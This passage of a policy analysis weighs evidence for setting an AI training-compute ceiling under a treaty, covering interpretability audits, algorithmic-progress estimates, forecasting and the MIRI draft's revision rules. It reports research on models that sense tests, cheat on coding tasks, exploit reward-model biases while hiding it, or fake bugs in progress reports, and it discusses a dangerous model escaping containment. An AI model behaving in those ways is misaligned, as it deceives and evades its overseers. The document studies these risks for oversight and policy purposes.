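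The lens could still help testers decide how far to trust a passing result. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" register compared with a hundred unrelated words. When they rewrote 11 sets of tests to look more like real use, the model's average score fell on all 11, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. Testers could use a score like this to make their tests more convincing. However, the score doesn't reliably separate tests from real use, since four of the 16 evaluations they examined scored no higher than real coding sessions.

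### Audits with planted traits

Researchers can test an inspection method by planting a trait in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes such an exercise at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the essay doesn't compare teams with and without the tools, so it doesn't show how much the tools helped.

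Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models with planted traits. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of this model's answers, but they almost never appeared when an unmodified model answered. The other had learned to exploit supposed biases in the software that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked this model to multiply 17 by 23.

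Finding both traits is only weak evidence that auditors could find hidden traits in other models. If the two models were a random sample of all models with hidden traits, the result would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. The researchers also knew the traits when they chose which words to count, and real auditors wouldn't. The cheating model showed no sign of its trait on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only other subjects would have missed it.

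### Predicting larger models

If a model passes a safety test, the result supports a compute ceiling only up to the amount used to train that model. An explanation of how a capability works could support a higher ceiling, if researchers also knew how the parts of the model that produce the capability change as models grow.

Such a prediction would have to be very reliable. In the running example, an agency that knew 10^26.7 FLOP was safe would still face a 13.9% chance that danger begins within the next order of magnitude. Suppose researchers predict that danger doesn't begin in that range, and that they would make this prediction 95% of the time if it were true. The agency should then allow the extra order of magnitude only if the researchers would make the same prediction less than 6% of the time if danger did begin there.

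Current explanations are far from this. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, appeared in the lens in order, followed by the answer, 49. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled," the answer correctly changed to 70. But the lens didn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and most of the influence on the answer came from activity the lens can't identify. Explaining how a model plans a cyberattack would be much harder.

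One promising lead is Anthropic's report that when researchers removed the strongest of the patterns the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. If dangerous capabilities depend on the same patterns, it would help to know how those patterns develop with scale. In one experiment, larger models were better at keeping an idea active while copying out an unrelated sentence, but Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the whole structure changes with model size. An agency that trained its own series of small models to forecast test scores could study this question in the same models.

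### Correcting models

Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to change how a model behaves. They took 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly finished and interrupted each with a question, such as what the most honest thing to do was. They then trained the model only on answers that followed Anthropic's written principles, not on how to finish the tasks.

After the training, the model was more honest even when nobody interrupted it. In 27 cases where an AI agent had faked a software bug, the researchers put the model in the agent's place and asked for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had made more active, the scores rose again to 0.22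 and 0.23, so much of the improvement seems to depend on those concepts. The researchers don't yet know how widely the method works.

Suppose a better method of this kind halved the loss from crossing the danger point, from 100 units to 50. In the running example, the best ceiling without any test would rise from 10^25.16 to 10^25.59 FLOP, even though nobody would know more about where danger begins. If an agency also took the method as evidence that danger was half as likely, it would count the same benefit twice and set the ceiling at 10^26.08 FLOP, about three times the best ceiling.

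Correction also helps only if developers use it, so an agency could include it in its calculation only if every developer below the ceiling had to apply it. Correction could also make inspection less informative. If a developer trained a model until suspicious words no longer appeared in the lens, their absence would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

### Can a regulator rely on it?

Amodei thinks interpretability can become a reliable check on models. A deceptive model can give testers whatever answers they want, and he compares relying on its behavior to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's flaws and what dangerous knowledge it has. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He thought it was too early to make such scans compulsory, because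 it wasn't clear what a law should require.

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that does this research on language models. He once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but his *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that it has problems as deep as those of ordinary tests. The tools make errors, models store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and it is extremely hard to prove that researchers have missed nothing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, he explained why his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to work it could check on current ones. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that he had become "a big convert to probes," simple detectors that researchers train to spot one property in a model's internal state.

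Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability alongside other safeguards, partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. Inspection adds most to an evaluation when their errors differ. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability can become. How reliable it needs to be depends on how large the loss could be. With a loss of 100 units, an inspection that catches five-sixths of the dangerous models that pass the tests would support a training ceiling of 10^26.7 FLOP. With a loss of 80,000, the figure used earlier for human extinction, the same inspection would support a ceiling of only about 10^23.4, and one that caught 99.9% would support about 10^26.0. Nanda suggests 99.9% as a rough standard for a highly reliable safeguard, and he doubts that researchers can reach it without a breakthrough.

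One reader of Nanda's post was more hopeful, citing a probe that the reader said detected deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. His doubt matters for a ceiling because the agency would always be deciding about models that are new or don't exist yet. Another reader, also hopeful, argued that if a safe model and a dangerous one gave the same test results, only internal evidence could distinguish them. That is a good reason to develop better inspections, but it doesn't make current ones reliable.

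An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, claims that other methods can probably do anything interpretability can, and do it better. The blackmail experiment is a partial counterexample. Testers could have made the scenario more realistic instead, but with the lens they could see which words to suppress and measure the effect.

### Proving that a capability is absent

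None of these methods can certify that a model lacks a capability. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, while even a small one might contain a billion or more. On those figures, that is about 3% at most. The patterns that the Jacobian lens reads never account for more than a tenth of the variation in a model's internal state. The lens misses some concepts that take more than one word to name, and well-practiced behavior can bypass it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore decline to say that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

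A suspicious interpretability result can justify further tests or a lower compute ceiling, but a clean result shouldn't raise the ceiling much until somebody has measured how often dangerous models produce clean results.

To measure what interpretability adds, a regulator would need models with planted dangerous abilities, because a method that finds bad intentions may not find hidden abilities. One team would prepare these models and mix them with harmless ones, and auditors from another organization would inspect them without knowing which were which. Some auditors would work without interpretability tools, for comparison. To show with 95% confidence that evaluation and inspection together miss fewer than 5% of dangerous models, the auditors would have to examine 59 dangerous models and catch every one. If they missed one, they would need 93 in total.

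The regulator would also need to test the tool against answers that don't come from another uncertain tool. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI auditor the lens and asked it to judge 18 claims about a model's internal reasoning. The auditor did about as well as one with a more elaborate tool in four of six cases and much worse in the other two. But the researchers took the correct answers from earlier work with the more elaborate tool, so the test partly measured whether the two tools agreed.

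Developers could avoid this problem by planting abilities in existing models with a little extra training, which is much cheaper than training 59 new models. But a planted ability may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training, in which case the real miss rate would be higher than the measured one.

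## Which evidence would move the estimate most?

Capability evaluations, uplift studies and interpretability all help show what a particular model can do. To turn that into an estimate of onset compute, an agency must also know how much compute went into the model, how capability rises with compute, and how quickly better methods are reducing the compute needed. Research could improve its knowledge of each, so the agency has to choose which to study first.

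### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose the agency estimates onset compute by working up from a model that already exists:

X = R + D − G

R is the base-ten logarithm of that model's training compute. D is how many more orders of magnitude of compute it would take to reach a dangerous level of capability with the same methods. G is how many orders of magnitude better methods will have saved by the time the ceiling applies. In the running example, whose figures are invented, R could be 26.7, D 3.3 and G 1.0, which gives the usual central estimate of 29.

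D depends on two unknowns: how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and how fast capability rises with compute. That makes four unknowns in all. If their errors are independent, their variances add up to the variance of X, 1.5², or 2.25. The table shows one invented way to divide that variance among them, with the loss from crossing the danger point at 100 units as before.

| Unknown | Variance | Value of learning it alone | Value of learning it last |
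|---|---|---|---|
| Which capability level is dangerous | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| How much compute better methods save | 0.8 | 0.77 | 2.8 |
| How capability rises with compute | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| How much compute existing models used | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

Learning all four exactly would be worth 4.4 units, but the values of learning each one alone add up to only 2.2. The difference arises because the safety margin is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Learning exactly which capability level is dangerous would remove 44% of the variance but reduce the standard deviation only from 1.5 to 1.12. The margin would shrink by less than a quarter, from 3.84 to 2.99 orders of magnitude.

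The last column shows the value of resolving each unknown once the agency knows the other three. Finding out how much compute existing models used is worth ten times as much when it comes last as when it comes first, because it then removes the last reason for a margin. A funder who valued each project separately would therefore spend too little on the whole program. But if one unknown can't be resolved, resolving the others is less useful. If the agency never learns which capability level is dangerous, learning the other three exactly is worth only 1.3 units.

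Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* already separates the unknowns, with one distribution for the compute that a capability requires and another for progress in methods. It starts from the rate of progress in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and applies a multiplier because other kinds of AI may progress at a different pace.

### How fast do methods improve?

The rate at which methods improve is the easiest of the four to compare with real research, because several groups have estimated it, though their estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates and adds its author's best guess. The table below also includes two figures from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher is a MIRI researcher and the first author of MIRI's draft agreement.

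| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Saving over two years (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho et al. (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Ho et al. (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 times | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times | 2.4 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 60 times | 3.6 |

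(Pre-training is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text.)

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 400 over two years. In the running example, G is 1.0, on the assumption of two years of threefold annual progress. If progress were 60-fold a year, the central estimate would fall to 10^26.4 FLOP, and the best ceiling would fall from 10^25.16 to about 10^22.6 FLOP.

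The ranges around these figures are also wide. The 95% interval for the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 around its guess, and Scher estimates 20 times a year overall, with an interval of 2 to 200. If the interval of 2 to 50 is right, the saving over two years has a variance of about 1.2, compared with 0.8 in the example. That would make how fast methods improve more uncertain than the dangerous capability level. With Scher's interval, the variance would be 2.4, more than all four parts of the example combined.

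All these estimates are based on existing models and require each model's training compute, capability score and release date. According to Epoch AI, developers often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks are useful for long because models soon get nearly everything right. One approach draws a line through the models that reached a given capability level with less and less compute. Each line has only a handful of models, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If methods improved that much every month, the compute needed to reach a given capability level would fall by a factor of more than 200 million a year.

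The other approach is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. This gives steadier results, but they depend on the model's assumptions. Epoch AI gives the example of a paper that assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who produced one of the other estimates, argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

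Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks, then fitted lines to measure how quickly the least compute needed for each score had fallen. Depending on the score, it fell by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year. The median was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the score levels he trusted most was about 60. As a check, he compared two Qwen models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 40-fold a year.

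This method probably makes progress look too fast. It always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend. Progress can also look too fast if the first model to reach a level is wasteful. For example, Grok 3 set the starting point for one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly an order of magnitude less compute, a drop too large to come from a week's improvement in methods.

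A commenter argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models trained with a lot of compute. Scher left both out and got an average factor of 44 a year and the same median, 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

Scher and the commenter then made forecasts that were closer to each other than their argument suggested. In September 2025, the least compute used to train any model scoring at least 65 was about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would reach that score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter predicted 3 × 10^23. These forecasts imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 a year and about 13 a year, respectively. That year is now over, so anyone with good compute figures for the small models of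 2026 could check both predictions, provided they scored the models on the same version of the index.

### Which rate does a ceiling need?

The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has reached it. Frontier progress is how much improvements in methods help developers reach capabilities that no model has had.

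Catching up is usually easier than getting there first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained this way. Scher includes them, because future developers will use existing models too.

The right rate for a ceiling depends on the danger the ceiling is meant to prevent. If an existing model already has the dangerous capability, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does for cyberattacks, the agency needs the catch-up rate. If an agreement leaves large models in use, developers can still use them to train other models. The catch-up rate would be lower if few people could use those large models. Developers can restrict who uses a model this way. Scher, for example, mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

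For superintelligence, the agency needs the frontier rate, because there is no superintelligent model to copy. Epoch AI points out that training on a larger model's outputs lets a small model approach the larger one's capabilities but not exceed them. Scher's 60 times a year is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for superintelligence is falling. Three times a year isn't necessarily right either, because it covers only pre-training up to 2023 and leaves out later improvements in how developers refine models after the main run. MIRI itself noted, when citing that figure, that more recent data pointed to a much faster trend.

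The agency also needs a rate for models small enough to be legal, and the benefit of a new method can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending these trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, equivalent to about 2.2 times a year. Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

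If much of the measured progress comes from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, a ceiling would slow progress by stopping the growth in scale. It might also make new ideas harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review in which the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But better data could still bring large gains below the ceiling. Epoch AI thinks data explains much of the progress so far, including most of the recent improvement while training compute was growing little.

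The MIRI draft would also restrict research on methods. MIRI says monitors would probably check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only methods from before the agreement. If this worked, G would stop growing once the agreement took effect, and the agency would mainly need to know how far methods had come by then. MIRI admits that it would be betting that illicit research would not make superintelligence possible below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would be checking.

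### Training after the main run, and compute spent in use

Even an exact rate for pre-training would leave out other sources of capability, such as post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much training compute for the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. It also estimates that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025. If an agency counted only pre-training, its figure for a model's compute would become less accurate over time.

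The other is the compute people use to run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer. This doesn't count toward a training ceiling, but it can make a model more dangerous. Scher scores each model at its highest reasoning setting because, he argues, a harmful task costs little compared with many attackers' budgets. He cites research in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter replied that cost still matters for many economically useful tasks. Scher's choice is better for setting a ceiling, because the agency has to plan for an attacker who is willing to pay.

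### Asking forecasters which questions matter

An invented division of the variance can show how the values combine, but not which unknown is largest. One way to find out is to ask people how much the answer to a particular question would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked eight superforecasters to estimate how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk. After a quick first round, they studied 13 questions in more depth.

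Let r be the estimated risk today, p the probability of the event, r₁ the risk if it happens and r₀ the risk if it doesn't. The score is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove:

Score = 1 − [p × H(r₁) + (1 − p) × H(r₀)] / H(r)

Here H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest when q is one half. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives an event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise they would raise it to 29.7%. The score is 5%, which is high for this study. It isn't higher, even though the event would cut the estimated risk by three-quarters, because the event probably won't happen.

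The superforecasters' highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of things like voting or access to their money. The best of the popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference.

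The order of the questions is much less certain. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions, and one person's forecasts could put a question near the top. The question about AI depriving people of basic rights scored so well mainly because one superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance but would make extinction a hundred times more likely. Quick judgments were also a poor guide to experts' later judgments. A question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of the first round came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

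The scores also suggest any single piece of evidence in the next few years will change people's views only a little. For a small group of experts worried about AI, questions about events up to 2030 removed an average of 0.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions about later decades.

In an earlier project, people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks looking for questions that would bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the best question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its progress were expected to close less.

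A test result may have a larger effect when it concerns a specific danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If the chance of danger at every low level of compute also rose fivefold, the best ceiling in the running example would fall from 10^25.16 to 10^24.31 FLOP.

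An agency could adapt the Forecasting Research Institute's method to set a ceiling by asking forecasters about onset compute instead of extinction. But the questions that remove the most uncertainty aren't always the most useful. In the running example, learning whether danger begins below 10^30 FLOP would remove five times as much uncertainty as learning whether it begins below 10^26. Yet it would be worth slightly less, 1.2 units versus 1.3, because the answer about 10^26 bears directly on the ceilings the agency is considering. So forecasters would also have to say which ceiling they would choose after each answer.

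### Cost and speed

A study's value also depends on how much of an unknown it can resolve, and how soon. The shares below are rough guesses at how much of the variance each kind of evidence could remove in the running example.

| Evidence | Variance it removes | Value (units) | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training compute | 0.35 | 0.31 | Weeks | Very low |
| Controlled retraining below the ceiling | 0.55 | 0.51 | Months | A few million dollars |
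| Better tests of dangerous capabilities | 0.4 | 0.36 | Months or longer | Varies widely |
| A larger uplift trial | 0.2 | 0.18 | Over a year | Up to about $11 million |

At an illustrative price of $1 trillion per order of magnitude of compute, even the uplift trial would be worth $180 billion, so the cost of gathering evidence hardly matters. The time it takes matters more, because methods keep improving while the agency waits.

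Disclosure means that developers tell the agency how much compute they used, especially for models that somebody has already judged dangerous. Developers have these records, so disclosure could happen almost immediately. In the running example, it removes all of the 0.15 for compute used, which alone would be worth 0.13 units. The value in the table is higher because better compute figures would also improve estimates of how fast methods progress, removing an assumed quarter of that variance. For example, Scher left out OpenAI's o1 because he had no reliable compute figure for it. o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it might have produced a slower rate of progress.

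To be useful, a disclosure would have to give the agency separate compute figures for the main run, post-training and any larger model used as a teacher. The agency would also need a way to check these figures, since a developer might underreport compute to stay under a limit. If underreporting were common, disclosure could make the estimate worse.

Controlled retraining would measure progress in methods directly. Researchers would train a series of models of increasing size with the methods of each of several years, such as 2023, 2025 and 2026, and compare how much compute each year's methods needed to reach the same scores. They could then swap one ingredient at a time, such as the data, to see where the gains came from. The LSTM experiments worked this way but stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 100,000 times that much compute.

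A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. If cost is proportional to compute, training one model at each of 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP with each of the three sets of methods would cost about $3.3 million. The experiment would also show how capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, so the table is based on the assumption that it would remove half the variance from each of these two unknowns. Developers would have to share their methods and data, which they usually keep secret.

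Retraining can't predict future inventions, and some methods only work at large scale. Epoch AI notes that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same training became very important for much larger models. These limits matter less for deciding what is safe below the ceiling than for predicting what lies far above it.

Only two items in the table, better tests and uplift trials, provide evidence about which capability level is dangerous. Inspecting models' internals would help mainly by making the tests more reliable. Each result applies to only one danger, though, so the table shows these methods resolving a fairly small share of the largest unknown.

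If all four kinds of evidence worked as assumed and their findings didn't overlap, together they would be worth 1.7 units, more than the 1.4 they are worth separately.

### A ranking and what would reverse it

On these assumptions, controlled retraining would move the estimate most. Disclosure should still come first because it is quick and cheap, and because the compute figures would make other research more accurate. Better tests come next, followed by a larger uplift trial. The largest unknown in the example is which capability level is dangerous, but current methods can resolve too little of that uncertainty to put tests at the top.

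The ranking would change if the agency could revise its ceiling often. The error in a forecast of progress grows with time. With Epoch AI's interval, the variance is 0.3 over one year and 1.2 over two. An agency that reset the ceiling every year would have less need to know the rate of progress, and better tests would be worth more than retraining. A ban on research into new methods would change the ranking similarly if it worked.

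An uplift trial should come first if the ceiling on training compute is low because of the danger of biological weapons, and last if the concern is superintelligence.

The most important assumption is that a study's value depends on how much variance it removes. A good test can be worth much more than this suggests, because it can rule out danger at low levels of compute, where the ceiling is. In the earlier example of a test on a model trained with 10^26.7 FLOP, reducing the miss rate (the share of dangerous models that pass) from 30% to 10% was worth about 0.6 units, more than the retraining experiment. So if researchers could measure their tests' miss rate and show a reduction like this, better tests would rank first.

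## Could a treaty act on better information?

Better evidence about onset compute is worth nothing if nobody can change the ceiling in response. The running example so far has a single agency that can change its ceiling at will, but under a treaty, rival governments would have to agree on each change.

### How the MIRI draft changes its ceiling

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, a technical body oversees the ceiling, supervised by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The technical body's head, the Director-General, can change the ceiling immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so both governments must support any lasting increase or decrease.

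The emergency power is useful mainly for lowering the ceiling, since a delay in raising it would rarely threaten anyone's security. But an emergency cut lasts only thirty days, so a developer who wanted to train a larger model could wait for it to expire. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General may renew the cut. The Director-General also needs the council's support for a second four-year term, and so may hesitate to offend either government.

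Two other provisions make cuts to the ceiling easier than they first appear. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government could in effect lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^22 by having its inspectors refuse every run in between. The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities. Both governments must agree to raise the ceiling, or to cut it below 10^22 for more than thirty days.

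Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but it could also keep an outdated ceiling in place. They note that governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, although they have adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty through conferences every five years. The draft allows for more council members, each with a veto. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a justified change, a council of two would adopt it 64% of the time and a council of five only 33%.

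### Evidence from below and above the ceiling

Article XIII of the draft lets the technical body test models that developers have declared to it. The results help it decide whether to revise the ceiling. The body's own officials, rather than the developers, run the tests at its facilities or at monitored data centers.

Tests of new models trained within the compute ceiling can justify lowering it, but they can't by themselves justify raising it, because a pass gives no information about larger models.

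Article XIII also covers older models that somebody has trained further under the agreement. Some of these were trained with hundreds of times more compute than the ceiling allows, so a pass would be evidence about much higher levels of compute. But that evidence would be about old methods and would become less relevant each year if methods kept improving.

The technical body could get newer evidence by using the draft's exceptions, which let it authorize training above the ceiling, under its own oversight, for safety evaluations. The council can veto these exceptions too, so one government could block both a study and the change it might support.

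In the running example, whose figures are invented, the best ceiling is 10^25.16 FLOP. Suppose the technical body trained a model with ten times that much compute, kept it locked away, and tested it perfectly. The result would be worth about 1.4 units, where one unit is the benefit of allowing another order of magnitude of compute. There is a 2.9% chance that danger begins at or below the amount of compute used in the experiment, and an escape by a dangerous model would lose 100 units. The experiment would therefore be worth the risk if a dangerous model had less than about a 50% chance of escaping. If the loss were 80,000 units, the figure used earlier for human extinction, the best ceiling would be much lower, and a run one order of magnitude above it would be worth the risk only if the chance of escape were below 25%. A real test would miss some dangers, so both limits are too high.

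### The cost of one-way revision

The study valued earlier cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 1.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. It is worth about 1.32 units to an agency that can raise or lower its ceiling. About 0.97 of this comes from raising the ceiling and 0.35 from lowering it, so a treaty that could only lower the ceiling would lose almost three-quarters of the study's value.

Increases account for most of the value because the study supports a higher ceiling in 84% of cases. But when it supports a cut, the cut is worth 2.2 units on average, about twice as much as an average increase, so a treaty that couldn't make cuts would lose the kind of change that is worth more each time.

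The loss of 100 units already accounts for the fact that governments can reverse a mistaken cut but not a catastrophe. This is the usual argument for making increases harder to make than cuts, but an agency that demanded extra evidence for increases on these grounds would be counting the harm twice.

Pressure from developers is a better reason. Developers gain when the ceiling rises, so evidence for an increase is more likely to be biased than evidence for a cut. One response would be to make every cut in full but only half of every increase. The table shows what the study is worth under different rules, both when it is accurate and when it overestimates onset compute without anyone noticing.

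| Revision rule | Accurate study | Overestimates by a factor of 10 | Overestimates by a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes in full | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Increases only | 0.97 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| Cuts only | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Full cuts, half of each increase | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The last rule gives up 0.39 units if the study is accurate, but it is worth about the same however biased the study is. It is better than making all changes in full if the chance of a tenfold overestimate is more than about 50%, or if the chance of a twentyfold overestimate is more than about 30%. An agency that thinks such overestimates are less likely than that should make increases in full. Banning all increases is a poor protection against bias, because even with the most biased study in the table, a ban gives up most of what the half-increase rule would gain.

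### Who produces the evidence

The MIRI draft would give the technical body much better information than outsiders have today. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training. It must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, while other countries may get only a summary of the test results. Those countries would have to rely on the two governments whose developers probably have the most to gain from a higher ceiling.

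Developers would still know more than anyone else about their own models, and they could choose what to report. In the evaluation used earlier, 30% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones pass. A pass by a model trained with 10^26.7 FLOP lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 6.3% to 2.1%. But if the developer runs three such tests, with independent errors, and reports just one pass whenever it gets at least one, the chance of danger after a reported pass is 4.2%, twice what the agency believes. If the developer had reported all three results and all were passes, the chance would be only 0.2%.

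An unpublished study can also be informative. Suppose a developer runs the study in the running example and will publish it only if it supports a higher ceiling. If the agency knows about the study and no results appear, it can infer that they didn't support a higher ceiling. The chance that its present ceiling is too high is then 3.2%, not 0.5%, and it should cut the ceiling to about 10^24.2 FLOP. If it doesn't know about the study, it will leave the ceiling unchanged. Developers should therefore have to register studies before starting them, as the researchers did with the main outcome of the laboratory trial with novices.

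Employees could report studies that their company had hidden. Under the draft, governments must protect people who report violations such as secret training runs or false declarations, and must offer them asylum. Contracts can't forbid such reports. But this may not protect someone who reveals that a company hid an unfavorable test. If the company never had to declare the test, hiding it may not be a violation, so the employee would have to argue that hiding it posed a serious risk of human extinction. Requiring companies to report all safety tests would fix this.

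Governments may also want to influence the evidence. A government whose developers are ahead might favor studies that support raising the compute ceiling, while one whose developers are behind might prefer to keep it low so that its rival can't get further ahead.

Controlled retraining, which came first in the earlier ranking of evidence, measures how much compute each year's methods save. The agency could use the results to decide how quickly to lower its ceiling, but a cheat could use them to choose training methods. The technical body would probably have to exempt the experiment from the draft's limits on training methods and keep the details secret.

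### Findings that expire

A raised ceiling can stay in place after the evidence for it is out of date. In the running example, the study raises the ceiling by about 1.1 orders of magnitude on average. If methods improve threefold a year, as MIRI estimates, that progress offsets the increase in about 2.4 years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, this takes just over a year, and at Scher's highest average of 60-fold, it takes less than eight months.

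The draft calls for a review conference every three years, although Scher and colleagues think this may be too slow. If methods improved threefold a year and the ceiling stayed the same between conferences, the chance that it was too high would rise from 0.5% to 5.4%. Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may continue despite the draft's limits on research. They also point out that somebody could discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it much more capable, so even unchanged models may need retesting.

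A treaty could deal with this by giving every increase an expiry date or lowering the ceiling automatically by half an order of magnitude a year. The council could stop the decline if new evidence showed it was unnecessary. When governments disagree, the treaty's default rule applies, so one veto can keep an outdated limit in place if the ceiling is fixed. If the ceiling falls automatically, a government that wants to keep it at its current level has to persuade the other.

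The risk is that a political quarrel would keep the ceiling falling even if methods had stopped improving. But a ceiling that falls too far does less harm than one that stays too high by the same amount.

### Waiting under a low or a high ceiling

Governments also have to choose a ceiling to apply until a study is finished. Suppose they are planning for five years and the study takes the first. That year brings only a fifth of the five-year benefits, but crossing the danger point during it would still lose 100 units.

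| Ceiling during the waiting year | Extra benefit compared with 10^24 | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 10^25.16 | 0.23 | 0.52 | −0.29 |
| 10^27 | 0.60 | 9.1 | −8.5 |

Waiting with the ceiling at 10^27 loses far more than the study is worth. It also makes the study less useful, since lowering the ceiling later wouldn't remove dangerous models that already exist. The best ceiling for the waiting year is roughly 10^24.3, lower than the best permanent one, because the benefits last only a year but the harm is permanent.

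This is a reasonable argument for a ceiling near MIRI's if useful evidence is coming soon. On these figures, a ceiling of 10^24 is better than one of 10^25.16 if the study arrives within about two years.

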